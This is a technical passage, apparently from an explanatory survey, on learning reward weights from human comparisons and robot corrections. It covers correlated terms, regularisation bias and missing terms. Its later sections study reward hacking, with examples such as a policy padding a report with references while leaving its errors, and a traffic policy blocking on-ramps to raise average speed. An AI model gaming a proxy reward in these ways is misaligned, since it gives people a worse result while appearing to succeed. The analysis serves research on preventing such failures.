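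If the two terms usually move in opposite directions, comparisons instead pin down the difference between their weights much better than the sum. At a correlation of −0.95, the variance of the difference is 1.03 and that of the sum is 40. The two overlapping penalties in the earlier crash example moved in opposite directions, so a set of comparisons made up mostly of such pairs would leave their total weight uncertain.

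### How a weight gets the wrong sign

Suppose people value staying in lane and staying off the kerb equally, with a true weight of 0.3 on each. In the 390 pairs where one drive does both and the other does neither, the true reward difference is 0.6, so people choose the better drive about 65% of the time. If they choose it 252 times, the fit estimates the sum of the weights as ln(252/138), or 0.60, which is correct.

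In the other 10 pairs, the two drives have equal true rewards, so each answer is like a coin toss. Suppose 7 of the 10 answers favour the drive that stayed in lane. The fit estimates the difference between the weights as ln(7/3), or 0.85. With a sum of 0.60 and a difference of 0.85, the lane weight is 0.72 and the kerb weight is −0.12. The learned reward scores a drive higher for hitting the kerb, although nobody who made the comparisons wanted that.

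Ten coin tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly about 34% of the time, so roughly one fit in three would give one of the two terms a negative weight. With a 10–0 split, which happens about once in 500 times, the fitted difference would grow without limit.

The lane weight is 0.42 too high and the kerb weight is 0.42 too low. These errors nearly cancel, so the model still predicts accurately for 39 of every 40 pairs like those in the data. Testing it on held-out comparisons of the same kind would therefore reveal little of the error. An engineer who looked at the weights would probably notice the negative sign, but might wrongly conclude that people don't mind drivers hitting the kerb.

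### A bound on the error

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound on the error of the maximum-likelihood fit, assuming a linear true reward and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N) + λB² ).

Here, ŵ is the fitted set of weights, w* is the true set, and I is the identity matrix. The constant B limits the length of the weights, and C is a fixed constant. The factor γ is smaller when rewards can be large, because people then answer some questions almost the same way every time, and those answers carry little information.

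The norm on the left measures the error according to how much the comparisons vary in each direction. Leaving λ aside, the squared norm of an error e is eᵀΣe, the average of (e·ψᵢ)² over the comparisons. This is the average squared error in the reward differences within the pairs people compared, so an error in the weights counts only to the extent that it changes those differences.

In the lane-and-kerb example, making both weights 0.1 too high gives a squared norm of 0.039, while making one 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low gives only 0.001. For opposite errors to reach 0.039, each would have to be about 0.62, twice the size of the true weights. A bound tight enough to guarantee a good estimate of the total would therefore still allow one weight to have the wrong sign.

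With exact redundancy, the error in the direction v contributes nothing to eᵀΣe, so the bound limits it only through the λ term. As the number of comparisons grows, this limit falls only to about C times B. Since we already assume that the weight vector has length at most B, the bound adds almost no information about this direction. Zhu and colleagues allow λ to be zero if Σ is invertible, or if the permitted weights exclude the directions in which the comparisons never vary.

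The bound is still useful for predicting people's answers to more comparisons of the same kind, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, no matter how many comparisons are used to fit it.

A better method of fitting the weights can't remove the difficulty without extra assumptions about them. Li and Xu prove a lower limit on the worst-case squared error of any method that estimates the weights from the comparisons. With enough comparisons, this limit is proportional to the trace of the inverse of Σ, divided by N. In the two-term example, the trace is 2 when the terms are uncorrelated and about 20.5 when their correlation is 0.95. Li and Xu's corresponding limit for errors in predicted answers depends on the number of weights, not on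 this trace.

### More comparisons of the same kind

More comparisons can separate the weights of nearly redundant terms, but precision improves slowly. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving them takes four times as many. If two terms have a correlation of 0.95, it takes about 4,100 comparisons to estimate each weight as precisely as 400 would if the terms were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it takes about 20,000.

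In the lane-and-kerb example, 4,000 comparisons with the same mix would include 100 pairs that set the two terms against each other. The chance that either weight gets the wrong sign would then fall from about a third to less than 1%. Adding 90 such pairs to the original 400 comparisons would have nearly the same effect, so methods for choosing comparisons can greatly reduce the number needed.

When terms are exactly redundant, extra comparisons don't help separate their weights. Each new feature difference also has v·ψ = 0, so it adds information only in other directions. A million comparisons of drives, with each distance given in both kilometres and miles, would determine the value of distance very precisely, but not how that value is divided between the two terms.

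### Large variance without large-sample bias

Correlation between terms makes the fitted weights vary widely from one sample of answers to another, but it doesn't bias them systematically as the sample grows, provided the model is correctly specified, the fit has no penalty, and the weights are identifiable. The model is correctly specified if people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of the listed terms. Zhu and colleagues show that the errors then approach a normal distribution centred on zero, with variances given by the inverse of the information matrix. Correlation between terms widens this distribution. If the reward leaves out something people care about, or if the fit includes a penalty, overlap can also cause a systematic bias.

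This result applies to large samples. Small samples produce some bias even in a correctly specified fit, but Li and Xu show that the leading part of this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the standard errors and cuts this part of the bias to a quarter.

The variance formulas may be accurate only for quite large samples. Li and Xu simulated a problem with 50 weights, in which the pool of possible comparisons had only about 2% as much variance in one direction as in the others. With 150 comparisons or fewer, most simulated sets of answers had no finite fit. The typical error came close to the theoretical minimum only at around 1,650 comparisons.

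They found a similar gap in a simulation based on a survey in which university employees chose between flights that differed in price, carbon emissions, departure airport and whether they were non-stop. With 24 weights and 192 comparisons, a finite fit almost always existed, but the average error was still well above the theoretical minimum, partly because some fits were very far off. The figures in the variance table are therefore probably too low when people make only a few comparisons per weight.

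Yan shows that the large-sample result also depends on a fixed number of parameters. In Yan's model, each new item adds a score to estimate. When the number of items grows but each pair is compared only a few times, the estimated covariate weights still converge to their true values, but with a bias that remains noticeable relative to the standard error. Yan proposes a correction for this bias. A reward with a fixed list of terms doesn't have this problem, but one that also includes a separate score for every response could.

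## When does overlap bias the weights and not only blur them?

Overlapping terms can push the weights in a consistent direction if the model is misspecified or the fit includes a penalty. More comparisons then make the estimates more precise without bringing them closer to the true weights. If the model is correctly specified and the fit has no penalty, more comparisons can correct the errors that correlated terms cause.

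### Composite terms

In the two-crash example, no weights on D (repair cost plus harm to others) and R (repair cost plus wear) reproduce the true cost, so the fitted weights can only approximate it.

Least squares makes the approximation easy to calculate. It picks the weights that minimise the average squared error in the reward differences. The logistic fit has no such simple solution, but least squares is its closest analogue. Suppose the true reward is −(repair + harm + wear), and the differences in repair, harm and wear across the comparisons are independent, each with a variance of 1. D and R then each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because they share repair. Each has a covariance of −2 with the true reward. The fitted weights satisfy

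2w_D + w_R = −2
w_D + 2w_R = −2,

so both are −2/3, and the fitted reward is

−(4/3) × repair − (2/3) × harm − (2/3) × wear.

Repair counts twice as much as harm to others, although people value them equally. The fit gives repair too much weight and the other two terms too little. Crash A now gets a penalty of 8.7 and crash B gets 11.3, so the reward function still ranks crash A above crash B, although A is actually worse.

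The designer's original weights were −1 and −1. Fitting reduced both by a third, so even with unlimited comparisons, the fitted reward would rank every pair of crashes exactly as the hand-set one did. The logistic fit has the same problem. If harm and wear vary in the same way, D and R play identical roles and must get equal weights.

The error is easy to miss because the fitted reward accounts for 8/9 of the variance in the true reward differences. If those differences are normally distributed, the fitted reward misranks only about 11% of pairs.

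The weights would be different with a set of comparisons in which wear had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1: about −0.92 on D and −0.17 on R. The small weight on R would rank the two crashes correctly, but only because wear would barely affect the reward. That would matter if a policy later learned to save on repairs by wearing out the car.

Three separate terms for repair, harm and wear remove the error. Least squares gives each a weight of −1, which matches the true cost exactly. Adding repair as a third term beside D and R also works, even though the list then has more overlap than before, because

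repair + harm + wear = D + R − repair.

The weights would be −1 on D, −1 on R and +1 on repair. The positive weight only cancels the double count, although it looks like a reward for damaging the car. If an engineer didn't allow positive weights on costs, the repair weight would be zero and the other two would go back to −2/3. Overlap doesn't cause this kind of bias as long as some permitted combination of the terms equals the true reward.

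### Penalties and duplicated terms

Regularisation introduces a bias even when the terms can express the true reward. Suppose a quantity has a total weight of W. As a single term, it incurs a squared penalty of (λ/2)W², where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the quantity appears as k identical terms, the penalty is smallest when each has a weight of W/k, and it comes to

k × (λ/2)(W/k)² = (λ/2)W²/k.

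The same total weight therefore incurs only 1/k of the penalty. Near its peak, the log-likelihood falls off roughly as (I/2)(W − W*)², where W* is the true weight and I is the information that the comparisons give about it. Adding the penalty and finding the best W gives

W = W* × I / (I + λ/k).

When I equals λ, the learned weight of a single term is half the true weight, while the weights of two copies add up to two thirds of it and those of four copies to four fifths.

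Suppose people care equally about distance and smoothness, the two are uncorrelated, and the reward lists distance twice. If both true weights are 1, the fitted weights total 0.67 for distance and 0.50 for smoothness. People would prefer a drive that gives up 1 unit of distance for 1.2 units of smoothness, but the fitted reward ranks that drive lower because it loses 0.67 and gains only 0.60.

More comparisons weaken this effect if the penalty stays fixed. When I is nine times λ, a single term keeps 90% of its weight and a duplicated one keeps 95%. But if an engineer applies the penalty to the average loss per comparison, its strength relative to the data stays the same, so more comparisons don't reduce the bias.

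The squared penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. If distance is listed twice, its total weight is the sum of two independent weights and has twice the variance of either one, which amounts to believing in advance that distance probably matters more. A cap on the length of the weight vector, like the one Biyik and colleagues use, has a similar effect. Under a cap of 1, a single weight can reach 1, but two equal weights can total 1.41.

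When two terms overlap but aren't copies, a squared penalty also moves weight from one to the other. Suppose two standardised terms have a correlation of 0.95, and people care about only the first, so the true weights are 1 and 0. When I equals λ, the penalty shrinks the sum of the weights to 66% of its true value but shrinks their difference to less than 5%, because the comparisons give so little information about it. The fitted weights are about 0.35 and 0.31, so the term people don't care about gets nearly as much weight as the one they do. The same shrinkage would have helped in the lane-and-kerb example, where the true weights were equal and the fit had exaggerated their difference.

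With a penalty on the absolute size of each weight, the number of exact copies of a feature doesn't affect their total weight. Weights of 0.5 and 0 incur the same penalty as weights of 0.25 and 0.25, because both pairs have a total absolute size of 0.5. The division of weight between the copies is therefore arbitrary. If the copies use different units, such as miles and kilometres, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the one with the larger numbers, in this case kilometres.

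Duplicates can have an advantage even without any penalty if training stops early. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that improves the fit. The weights of k identical terms all take the same step, so their total moves k times as fast as the weight of a single term. If a single term gets halfway to its true weight before training stops, two copies together get 75% of the way and four get 94%.

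| Copies | Squared penalty | Absolute-value penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The table gives the total fitted weight as a share of the true weight. Each method is set so that a single term reaches half its true weight. With early stopping, the gap closes if training continues, because all the totals eventually reach their true values.

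Some robots learn from too few examples to get that far. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, derive a rule for a robot arm that updates its weights whenever a person pushes it:

new weights = old weights + α × (φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)).

The constant α is the step size, and in Losey and colleagues' derivation it is also the variance of a normal prior around the robot's initial weights. They don't discuss duplicates, but under this rule two copies of a term would each take the full step, so the robot would learn about that quantity twice as fast. If the person makes only a few corrections, the other weights may never catch up.

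### Missing and noisy terms

If people care about something that has no term, the terms correlated with it take over some of its weight. Suppose the true reward is ax + bz, where x and z are standardised and have a correlation of ρ, and the list includes only x. Least squares then gives x a weight of

a + ρb.

If people don't care about x at all, it still gets a weight of ρb. In a logistic fit, leaving out a term also shrinks the remaining weights, because people's answers look less consistent than they are.

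Overlap among the listed terms can greatly magnify this bias. In the lane-and-kerb example, the two terms correlate at 0.95 and have true weights of 0.3 each. Suppose people also care about passenger comfort, with a weight of 0.5, but the reward has no term for it. Comfort correlates at 0.5 with staying in lane and at 0.4 with staying off the kerb. If the two listed terms were uncorrelated, least squares would give them weights of 0.55 and 0.50. With their correlation of 0.95, it gives staying in lane 0.92 and staying off the kerb −0.08.

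The missing term adds this much to the lane weight:

0.5 × (0.5 − 0.95 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.62.

Swapping 0.4 and 0.5 gives about −0.38 for the kerb weight. Dividing by 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1, turns a small difference between the two correlations into a large difference between the weights. The same factor causes variance inflation, but here the missing term gives the kerb weight the wrong sign, so more comparisons would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

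In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) observed weight moving to a correlated term in an experiment with 12 people. The researchers asked each person to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop, while keeping the cup away from their own body. The robot's cost function had terms for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, but none for distance from the person.

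For each demonstration, the robot estimated the weights and its confidence in them. Its confidence was high when the path, compared with 1,500 alternatives, looked close to the best one for some set of weights. In one arrangement, no set of weights explained the paths well, so the robot had low confidence in all of them. With the person in a different position, some paths that avoided the person also stayed clear of the laptop. From one such path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop.

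Other people in the same arrangement took a short path to the table without avoiding the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in its interpretation of these paths. When it combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was low, but it still favored distance from the laptop as the explanation. Demonstrations that separated the two distances reduced the error without eliminating it.

Mehta and Losey provide weaker evidence that missing terms matter. In an experiment with a real robot and a simulated human, their method outperformed both a method that used only pre-programmed terms and a method that first learned each missing term from ten extra demonstrations. This comparison measures the overall effect of a missing term, not how much of its weight passed to correlated terms. Tien and colleagues also studied missing information, by limiting what a reward model could observe in a simulated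 feeding task.

Measurement noise can have a similar effect. Suppose people care only about crash damage, with a weight of 1, and the robot estimates damage from camera images. The noise in the estimate has a quarter of the variance of the damage. If estimated damage is the only term, least squares gives it a weight of 0.8, because the term partly measures noise.

Now add impact speed, which the robot measures exactly and which has a correlation of ρ with damage. The weights become

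damage: (1 − ρ²) / (1.25 − ρ²)
speed: ρ × (1 − damage weight).

At a correlation of 0.8, damage gets a weight of 0.59 and speed gets 0.33. At 0.95, damage gets only 0.28 and speed gets 0.68, more than twice as much, though people care about speed only because of the damage. These weights are appropriate for predicting people's answers, since an exact measurement of speed can be more informative than a noisy measurement of damage, but they no longer represent what people care about.

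### Corrections that change several terms at once

A person can also give a robot feedback by physically moving its arm during a task. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turns each correction into comparisons in which the person prefers the corrected path to the one the robot had planned. In a dataset of 876 corrections from 120 people, these comparisons were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal.

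A correction rarely changes only what the person wanted to change. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. This also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Random side effects would average out over many corrections, but if the person's position tends to make them pull the arm the same way each time, the robot learns to value the side effect.

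Losey and colleagues simulated this problem with a robot that carries coffee to a table. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and had no preference about its distance from their body, but their corrections also tended to pull the cup towards them. Under the update rule above, which Losey and colleagues call all-at-once learning, the robot first learned to move closer to the person, who then had to undo what it had learned.

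Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, assumes that a person wants to change only one term at any moment. After each push, the robot updates only the weight of the term that changed most. For example, if a push changes the table term by 0.4 and the cup-angle term by 0.3, the robot updates only the table weight. This comparison makes sense only if the terms have comparable scales. In the simulation, the person had to correct the robot during an average of 3.56 time steps with this rule, compared with 5.24 for all-at-once learning. When the simulated person corrected the robot perfectly, the two rules performed identically.

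Losey and colleagues then tested both rules with 12 people and a real robot arm with seven joints. The reward had three terms: path length, distance from the table and the angle of the cup. Only the table weight started out wrong in one task, while both the table and angle weights did in the other. The researchers showed the participants the path they wanted and told them how each rule worked, but didn't tell them to correct one thing at a time.

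| One-at-a-time compared with all-at-once | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Error in cup angle on the final learned path | Smaller | Smaller |
| Error in table distance on the final learned path | Larger | Smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

Surprisingly, the rule that assumes people change one thing at a time helped more when they had two things to change. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is more useful when the teaching task is more complex. In the simpler task, it protected the angle weight, which was already correct, but made the table weight harder to fix, perhaps because the robot learned nothing about height from a push that happened to change the angle more. Participants thought they had less to undo with the one-at-a-time robot, but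 the rule had no significant effect on how long or how hard they pushed.

The study doesn't test heavily overlapping terms, and the one-at-a-time rule relies on an approximation that works poorly for them. In the full derivation, the robot would calculate how its best path would change if one weight changed, then compare the person's push with that change. This takes too long in real time, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own term. That isn't true of terms like D and R, because a path chosen to reduce one will often reduce the other. The rule does help with exact copies, because their total weight no longer moves twice as fast if it updates only one of them after each push.

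Bobu and colleagues take a different approach, in which the robot judges whether its terms can explain a correction at all. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known terms by the same amounts, and compares it with the push the person actually made. Its confidence is

k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much the person minds the effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup only happens to get closer, they were probably trying to change something else. The robot then makes only a small update, or none.

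They tested this method with 12 people in four tasks. In two of the tasks, the robot had a term for what the person was correcting, and the method did about as well as the usual update. In the other two, the term was missing, and the method significantly reduced both the final error and how much the weights moved during learning. Participants also noticed less unintended learning. In these cases, the robot doesn't learn what the person wanted, but it avoids learning a false preference.

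Correlated terms can make this check fail. When people moved the cup away from their body and also avoided the laptop, the robot was highly confident in the wrong explanation because the laptop term explained the path. Low confidence can reveal a missing term only if the listed terms are poor substitutes for it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to be worse in more flexible models, where some set of weights may always fit.

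Whether people correct a robot also depends on more than its error. Wang, Wang and Goncharova (2025) found in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* that people tended to withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot and give unnecessary ones to a highly competent robot. A method that treats the absence of a correction as approval would mistake the incompetent robot's uncorrected errors for behavior people approve of.

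People sometimes mean to change two things at once, which one-at-a-time learning doesn't allow for. Someone might lower a cup and straighten it in a single movement. If each push changes the height more than the angle, the robot will update only the height weight and never the angle weight. In the study by Losey and colleagues, people could change different terms at different moments, which may be why the rule still worked when two weights were wrong. It would work less well with people who habitually combine the changes.

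Updating every weight after each push isn't reliable either, because some pushes make sense only as part of a sequence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from the wet patch brings it closer to the other and squeezes the bag, so the person then has to move the second arm. A robot that learns from the first push alone would conclude that the person wants the bag squeezed.

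Li and colleagues instead evaluate the whole sequence of corrections. For each possible set of weights, they add up the rewards of the paths after each correction, counting later paths more, and subtract a penalty for the person's effort. The robot then calculates how well each set of weights explains the corrections as a group. In their user studies, this worked better than treating each correction separately or learning only from the final path.

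Ngui and colleagues avoid some of the ambiguity by keeping the robot's path fixed and letting the person move objects instead. In one test, a laptop that the robot should avoid was next to a cup that it could safely approach. When the researchers provided only examples of the robot moving away, all four models they tested penalised the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned a penalty close to the correct one. The researchers made these examples themselves and haven't yet tested whether other people would know which objects to move.

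## When does a wrong division of weight change what the trained policy does?

Dividing weight wrongly between two terms matters when the policy can change one term without a matching change in the other. If the terms rise and fall together whatever the policy does, only their total weight affects its behaviour, so a policy trained on wrongly divided weights can still behave exactly as people want.

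### Which outcomes the policy can reach

Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones and e = ŵ − w* the error. For any two outcomes A and B that a policy could bring about, the learned reward difference is

ŵ·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = w*·(φ(A) − φ(B)) + e·(φ(A) − φ(B)).

If the last part is zero for every pair of reachable outcomes, the learned reward ranks them all correctly, and training on it produces the same behaviour as training on the true weights. The test for identifiability used the same kind of product, but over the pairs that people compared. The learned reward can therefore rank outcomes wrongly when a policy can reach outcomes that differ in ways the compared pairs didn't.

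No policy can exploit a wrong division of weight between distance in kilometres and distance in miles, which have a fixed ratio. In the spoon-feeding task, the policy could exploit a wrong division because pushing the spoon past the mouth made the signed distance differ from the true distance.

Even when two terms can't be separated, their total weight has to be right relative to the other terms, and a penalty on large weights can make that total wrong.

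### The cheaper term wins

Suppose people care only about x₁, so the true reward is x₁, but the learned reward also includes x₂. Both terms are standardised and have a correlation of 0.95 in the data. For example, x₁ could be a report's accuracy and x₂ its number of references, which are correlated because careful writers attend to both. The fit gives x₁ a weight of 0.6 and x₂ a weight of 0.4.

On the data, this error is almost invisible. The correlation between learned and true reward is

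(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95) / √(0.6² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.99.

If the terms are normally distributed, the learned reward ranks about 96% of pairs correctly, and most of its mistakes are on pairs that people would find nearly equal.

Now suppose one unit of effort can raise x₁ by 1 or x₂ by 2.

| Use of the effort | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
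| Raise x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The policy raises x₂ and gains nothing that people want. It adds references and leaves the errors in the report.

If a unit of effort raises x₁ by a₁ or x₂ by a₂, the policy chooses x₂ whenever ŵ₂a₂ is greater than ŵ₁a₁. If x₂ were no easier to raise than x₁, the same wrong weights, 0.6 on x₁ and 0.4 on x₂, would do no harm, because the policy would still choose x₁. When x₂ is twice as easy to raise and the weights add up to 1, the policy switches to x₂ once the weight on x₂ passes a third. If x₂ were ten times as easy to raise, a weight of 0.1 would be enough. An engineer therefore can't predict whether the policy will go wrong from the size of the error in the weights alone.

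The policy's behavior also depends on why the features are correlated. The table assumes that raising x₁ doesn't change x₂. If checking facts also turned up references, so that each unit of x₁ added 0.95 units of x₂, raising x₁ would earn 0.6 + 0.38 = 0.98. This is more than the 0.8 from adding references alone, so the policy would do what people want with the same weights.

### Diminishing returns and shared effort

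Effort usually has diminishing returns, which makes the change in behaviour more gradual. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker divides effort among tasks that an employer measures unequally well. At the best division, for every term that gets some effort,

weight × extra amount of the term from a little more effort

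is the same. If it were higher for one term, moving effort there would raise the reward.

In the example, suppose the policy has one unit of effort to spend, where effort e₁ raises x₁ by √e₁ and effort e₂ raises x₂ by 2√e₂. The policy then puts 0.36 of its effort into x₁ and 0.64 into x₂. People gain 0.6, when they could have gained 1.

Wang and Huang propose predicting such distortions before deployment by dividing, for each term, the weight that drives the policy's behaviour by the true weight. A high ratio suggests that the policy may put too much effort into that term. But their claim that a higher ratio means more effort holds only if the terms have equal true weights and equal returns to effort, and they acknowledge that differences in returns can change the order. The paper derives its predictions from a model and doesn't test them on trained systems.

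Sometimes a better division of weight is enough to fix the behaviour. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) give the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and homework. Suppose scores rise in proportion to effort, and an hour of studying raises both scores by 2 while an hour of cheating raises only one of them by 3. If the test and homework each count for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for more than two thirds, cheating on the test adds more than studying. The overlap between the two scores helps here because studying is the only activity that raises both.

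If an hour of cheating improved a score by 5, no weights would make studying the best choice. A student could replace an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of cheating on each piece of work, get the same two scores and have 0.2 hours left to raise them. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no weighted sum can make the intended effort the best choice, neither can any other scoring rule that never lowers the grade when every score rises. A more elaborate formula with the same terms therefore wouldn't help, and the teacher would have to measure something else. The result assumes that students find the best use of their effort, which a well-trained policy may come close to doing.

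### Low error and high regret

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues study the general form of this problem in a post summarising their paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They measure a policy's failure by its regret:

regret = (best possible true reward − the policy's true reward) / (best possible − worst possible).

Regret ranges from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. Error-regret mismatch occurs when the learned reward has low average error on the training distribution, but the policy that maximises that reward has high regret. In the table above, that policy has a regret of 1 if the two uses of effort are the only options.

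Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution safe if every reward function with an average error of at most ε, as a fraction of the true reward's range, leads to a policy with regret below a limit L. A single reward function that meets the error bound but leads to regret of L or more makes the distribution unsafe, even if training would be unlikely to find it.

They prove that a distribution is safe for some small enough ε if it gives every combination of state and action a positive probability. But the ε they can guarantee is proportional to the probability of the rarest combination. If that probability is one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007, even in the most favourable case. No guarantee could allow an error more than √2 times as large as their formula allows.

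For a fixed ε, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the states and actions it visits have a total probability below ε. A reward function can then be far too high on those states and actions and accurate everywhere else, and its average error will hardly change. If at least 1/ε policies have regret of at least L and no two of them visit any of the same states and actions, every distribution is unsafe, because none can cover them all well enough. Fluri and colleagues suggest that chatbots may meet this condition, since a harmful answer can be written in many unusual styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space.

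These proofs apply less directly to a weighted sum of a few terms. Changing a weight changes the reward everywhere that term varies, so a linear reward's error can't be confined to one rare spot. The 0.6/0.4 reward goes wrong because its error, 0.4 × (x₂ − x₁), is small only while the terms stay close together. The gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the data, but the policy that raises only x₂ makes the gap 2, which is more than six standard deviations. Because x₁ is at its average and x₂ is only two standard deviations above its own, checking that each term stays within its usual range would miss the problem.

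Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis predicts, and they leave open how much of the failure seen in practice comes from this mismatch. Their results show that low error on the training data doesn't guarantee a good policy, but they don't estimate how often a trained policy will fail.

### Proxies that stop tracking the true reward

The mismatch is one way to describe reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward function it was given but badly on what people want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy they call the base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF.

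Their definition has two parts:

- A reward function is an r-correlated proxy if, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward.
- Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does.

In their traffic example, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is shorter total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximise average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp like this, so one could not have predicted the failure from the correlation in ordinary driving.

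Under an earlier definition by Joar Skalse and others, a proxy was unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scale. Almost any wrong division of weight would fail that standard. The correlation standard is much easier to meet, and a fitted reward that predicts new comparisons of the same kind well will usually meet it.

The 0.6/0.4 reward is a proxy with r ≈ 0.99. The policy that raises only x₂ isn't hacking it by this definition, because the true reward doesn't change. But if each unit of effort spent on x₂ also lowered x₁ by 0.1, the policy would still raise x₂, with a learned reward of 0.74, and the true reward would fall below the reference policy's. The definition is meant to identify policies that are worse than not optimising at all, so wasted effort doesn't always count as hacking.

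### What staying close to a reference policy repairs

If the correlation holds only for familiar behaviour, an obvious precaution is to keep the policy's behaviour familiar. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Each gain is the improvement in the true or learned reward over the reference policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, and χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The bound applies only if the reference policy has some chance of visiting every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

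The effect on the example is easy to calculate if x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed under the reference policy and effort shifts their averages without changing their spread. Each attempt counts as a single decision.

| Use of one unit of effort | Learned gain | Penalty, √((1 − r²)χ²) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on x₂ | 0.81 | About 100 million | 0 |
| All on x₁ | 0.61 | 21 | 1 |
| Two thirds on x₁, one third on x₂ | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

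The penalty rules out raising either x₁ or x₂ alone, because that would break the correlation in the data. People want only x₁ raised, but the policy that maximises the bound raises the two terms almost equally. It improves on the reference policy but wastes about a third of its effort.

RLHF normally uses a different penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows much more slowly as behaviour becomes unusual. A weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005, would let the policy put 77% of its effort into x₂, for a true gain of 0.23. Regularising the policy more strongly would limit the damage from the wrong division of weight, but it would not correct the weights, and no KL coefficient would raise the true gain above about 0.67.

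The theory has other limits:

- **No guaranteed improvement.** Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy could improve both rewards, but no policy makes the bound positive. Maximising the bound then prevents hacking and may achieve nothing else.
- **Small changes can add up.** Over many steps, slightly different actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on changes in actions alone, including the usual KL penalty, can't guarantee an improvement in general. This distinction doesn't arise when a chatbot's whole response counts as one action.
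- **Rare bad responses.** Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF with a KL penalty is unsafe in their worst-case sense if every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. With a small enough error and data that cover everything, regularisation can guarantee less regret than the reference policy's, provided the reference policy isn't already the best choice under the penalty.

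These results are compatible. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues compares the new policy with the reference policy and heavily penalises unusual behaviour. It doesn't guarantee low regret, because the reference policy may itself be far from the best.

Engineers also have to estimate the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by training a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that this network was often undertrained, so some policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never did. Training the network more thoroughly reduced the problem.

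Liu and colleagues also propose a method that considers every possible true reward with a given correlation to the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the reward is a weighted sum of known terms, only the weights are uncertain. In the example, just two standardised rewards built from x₁ and x₂ have the right correlation with the learned reward: x₁ itself and roughly 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. The best policy against the worse of the two again puts about two thirds of its effort into x₁. This is a sensible hedge, but we can't tell from the correlation alone which of the two rewards people have in mind.

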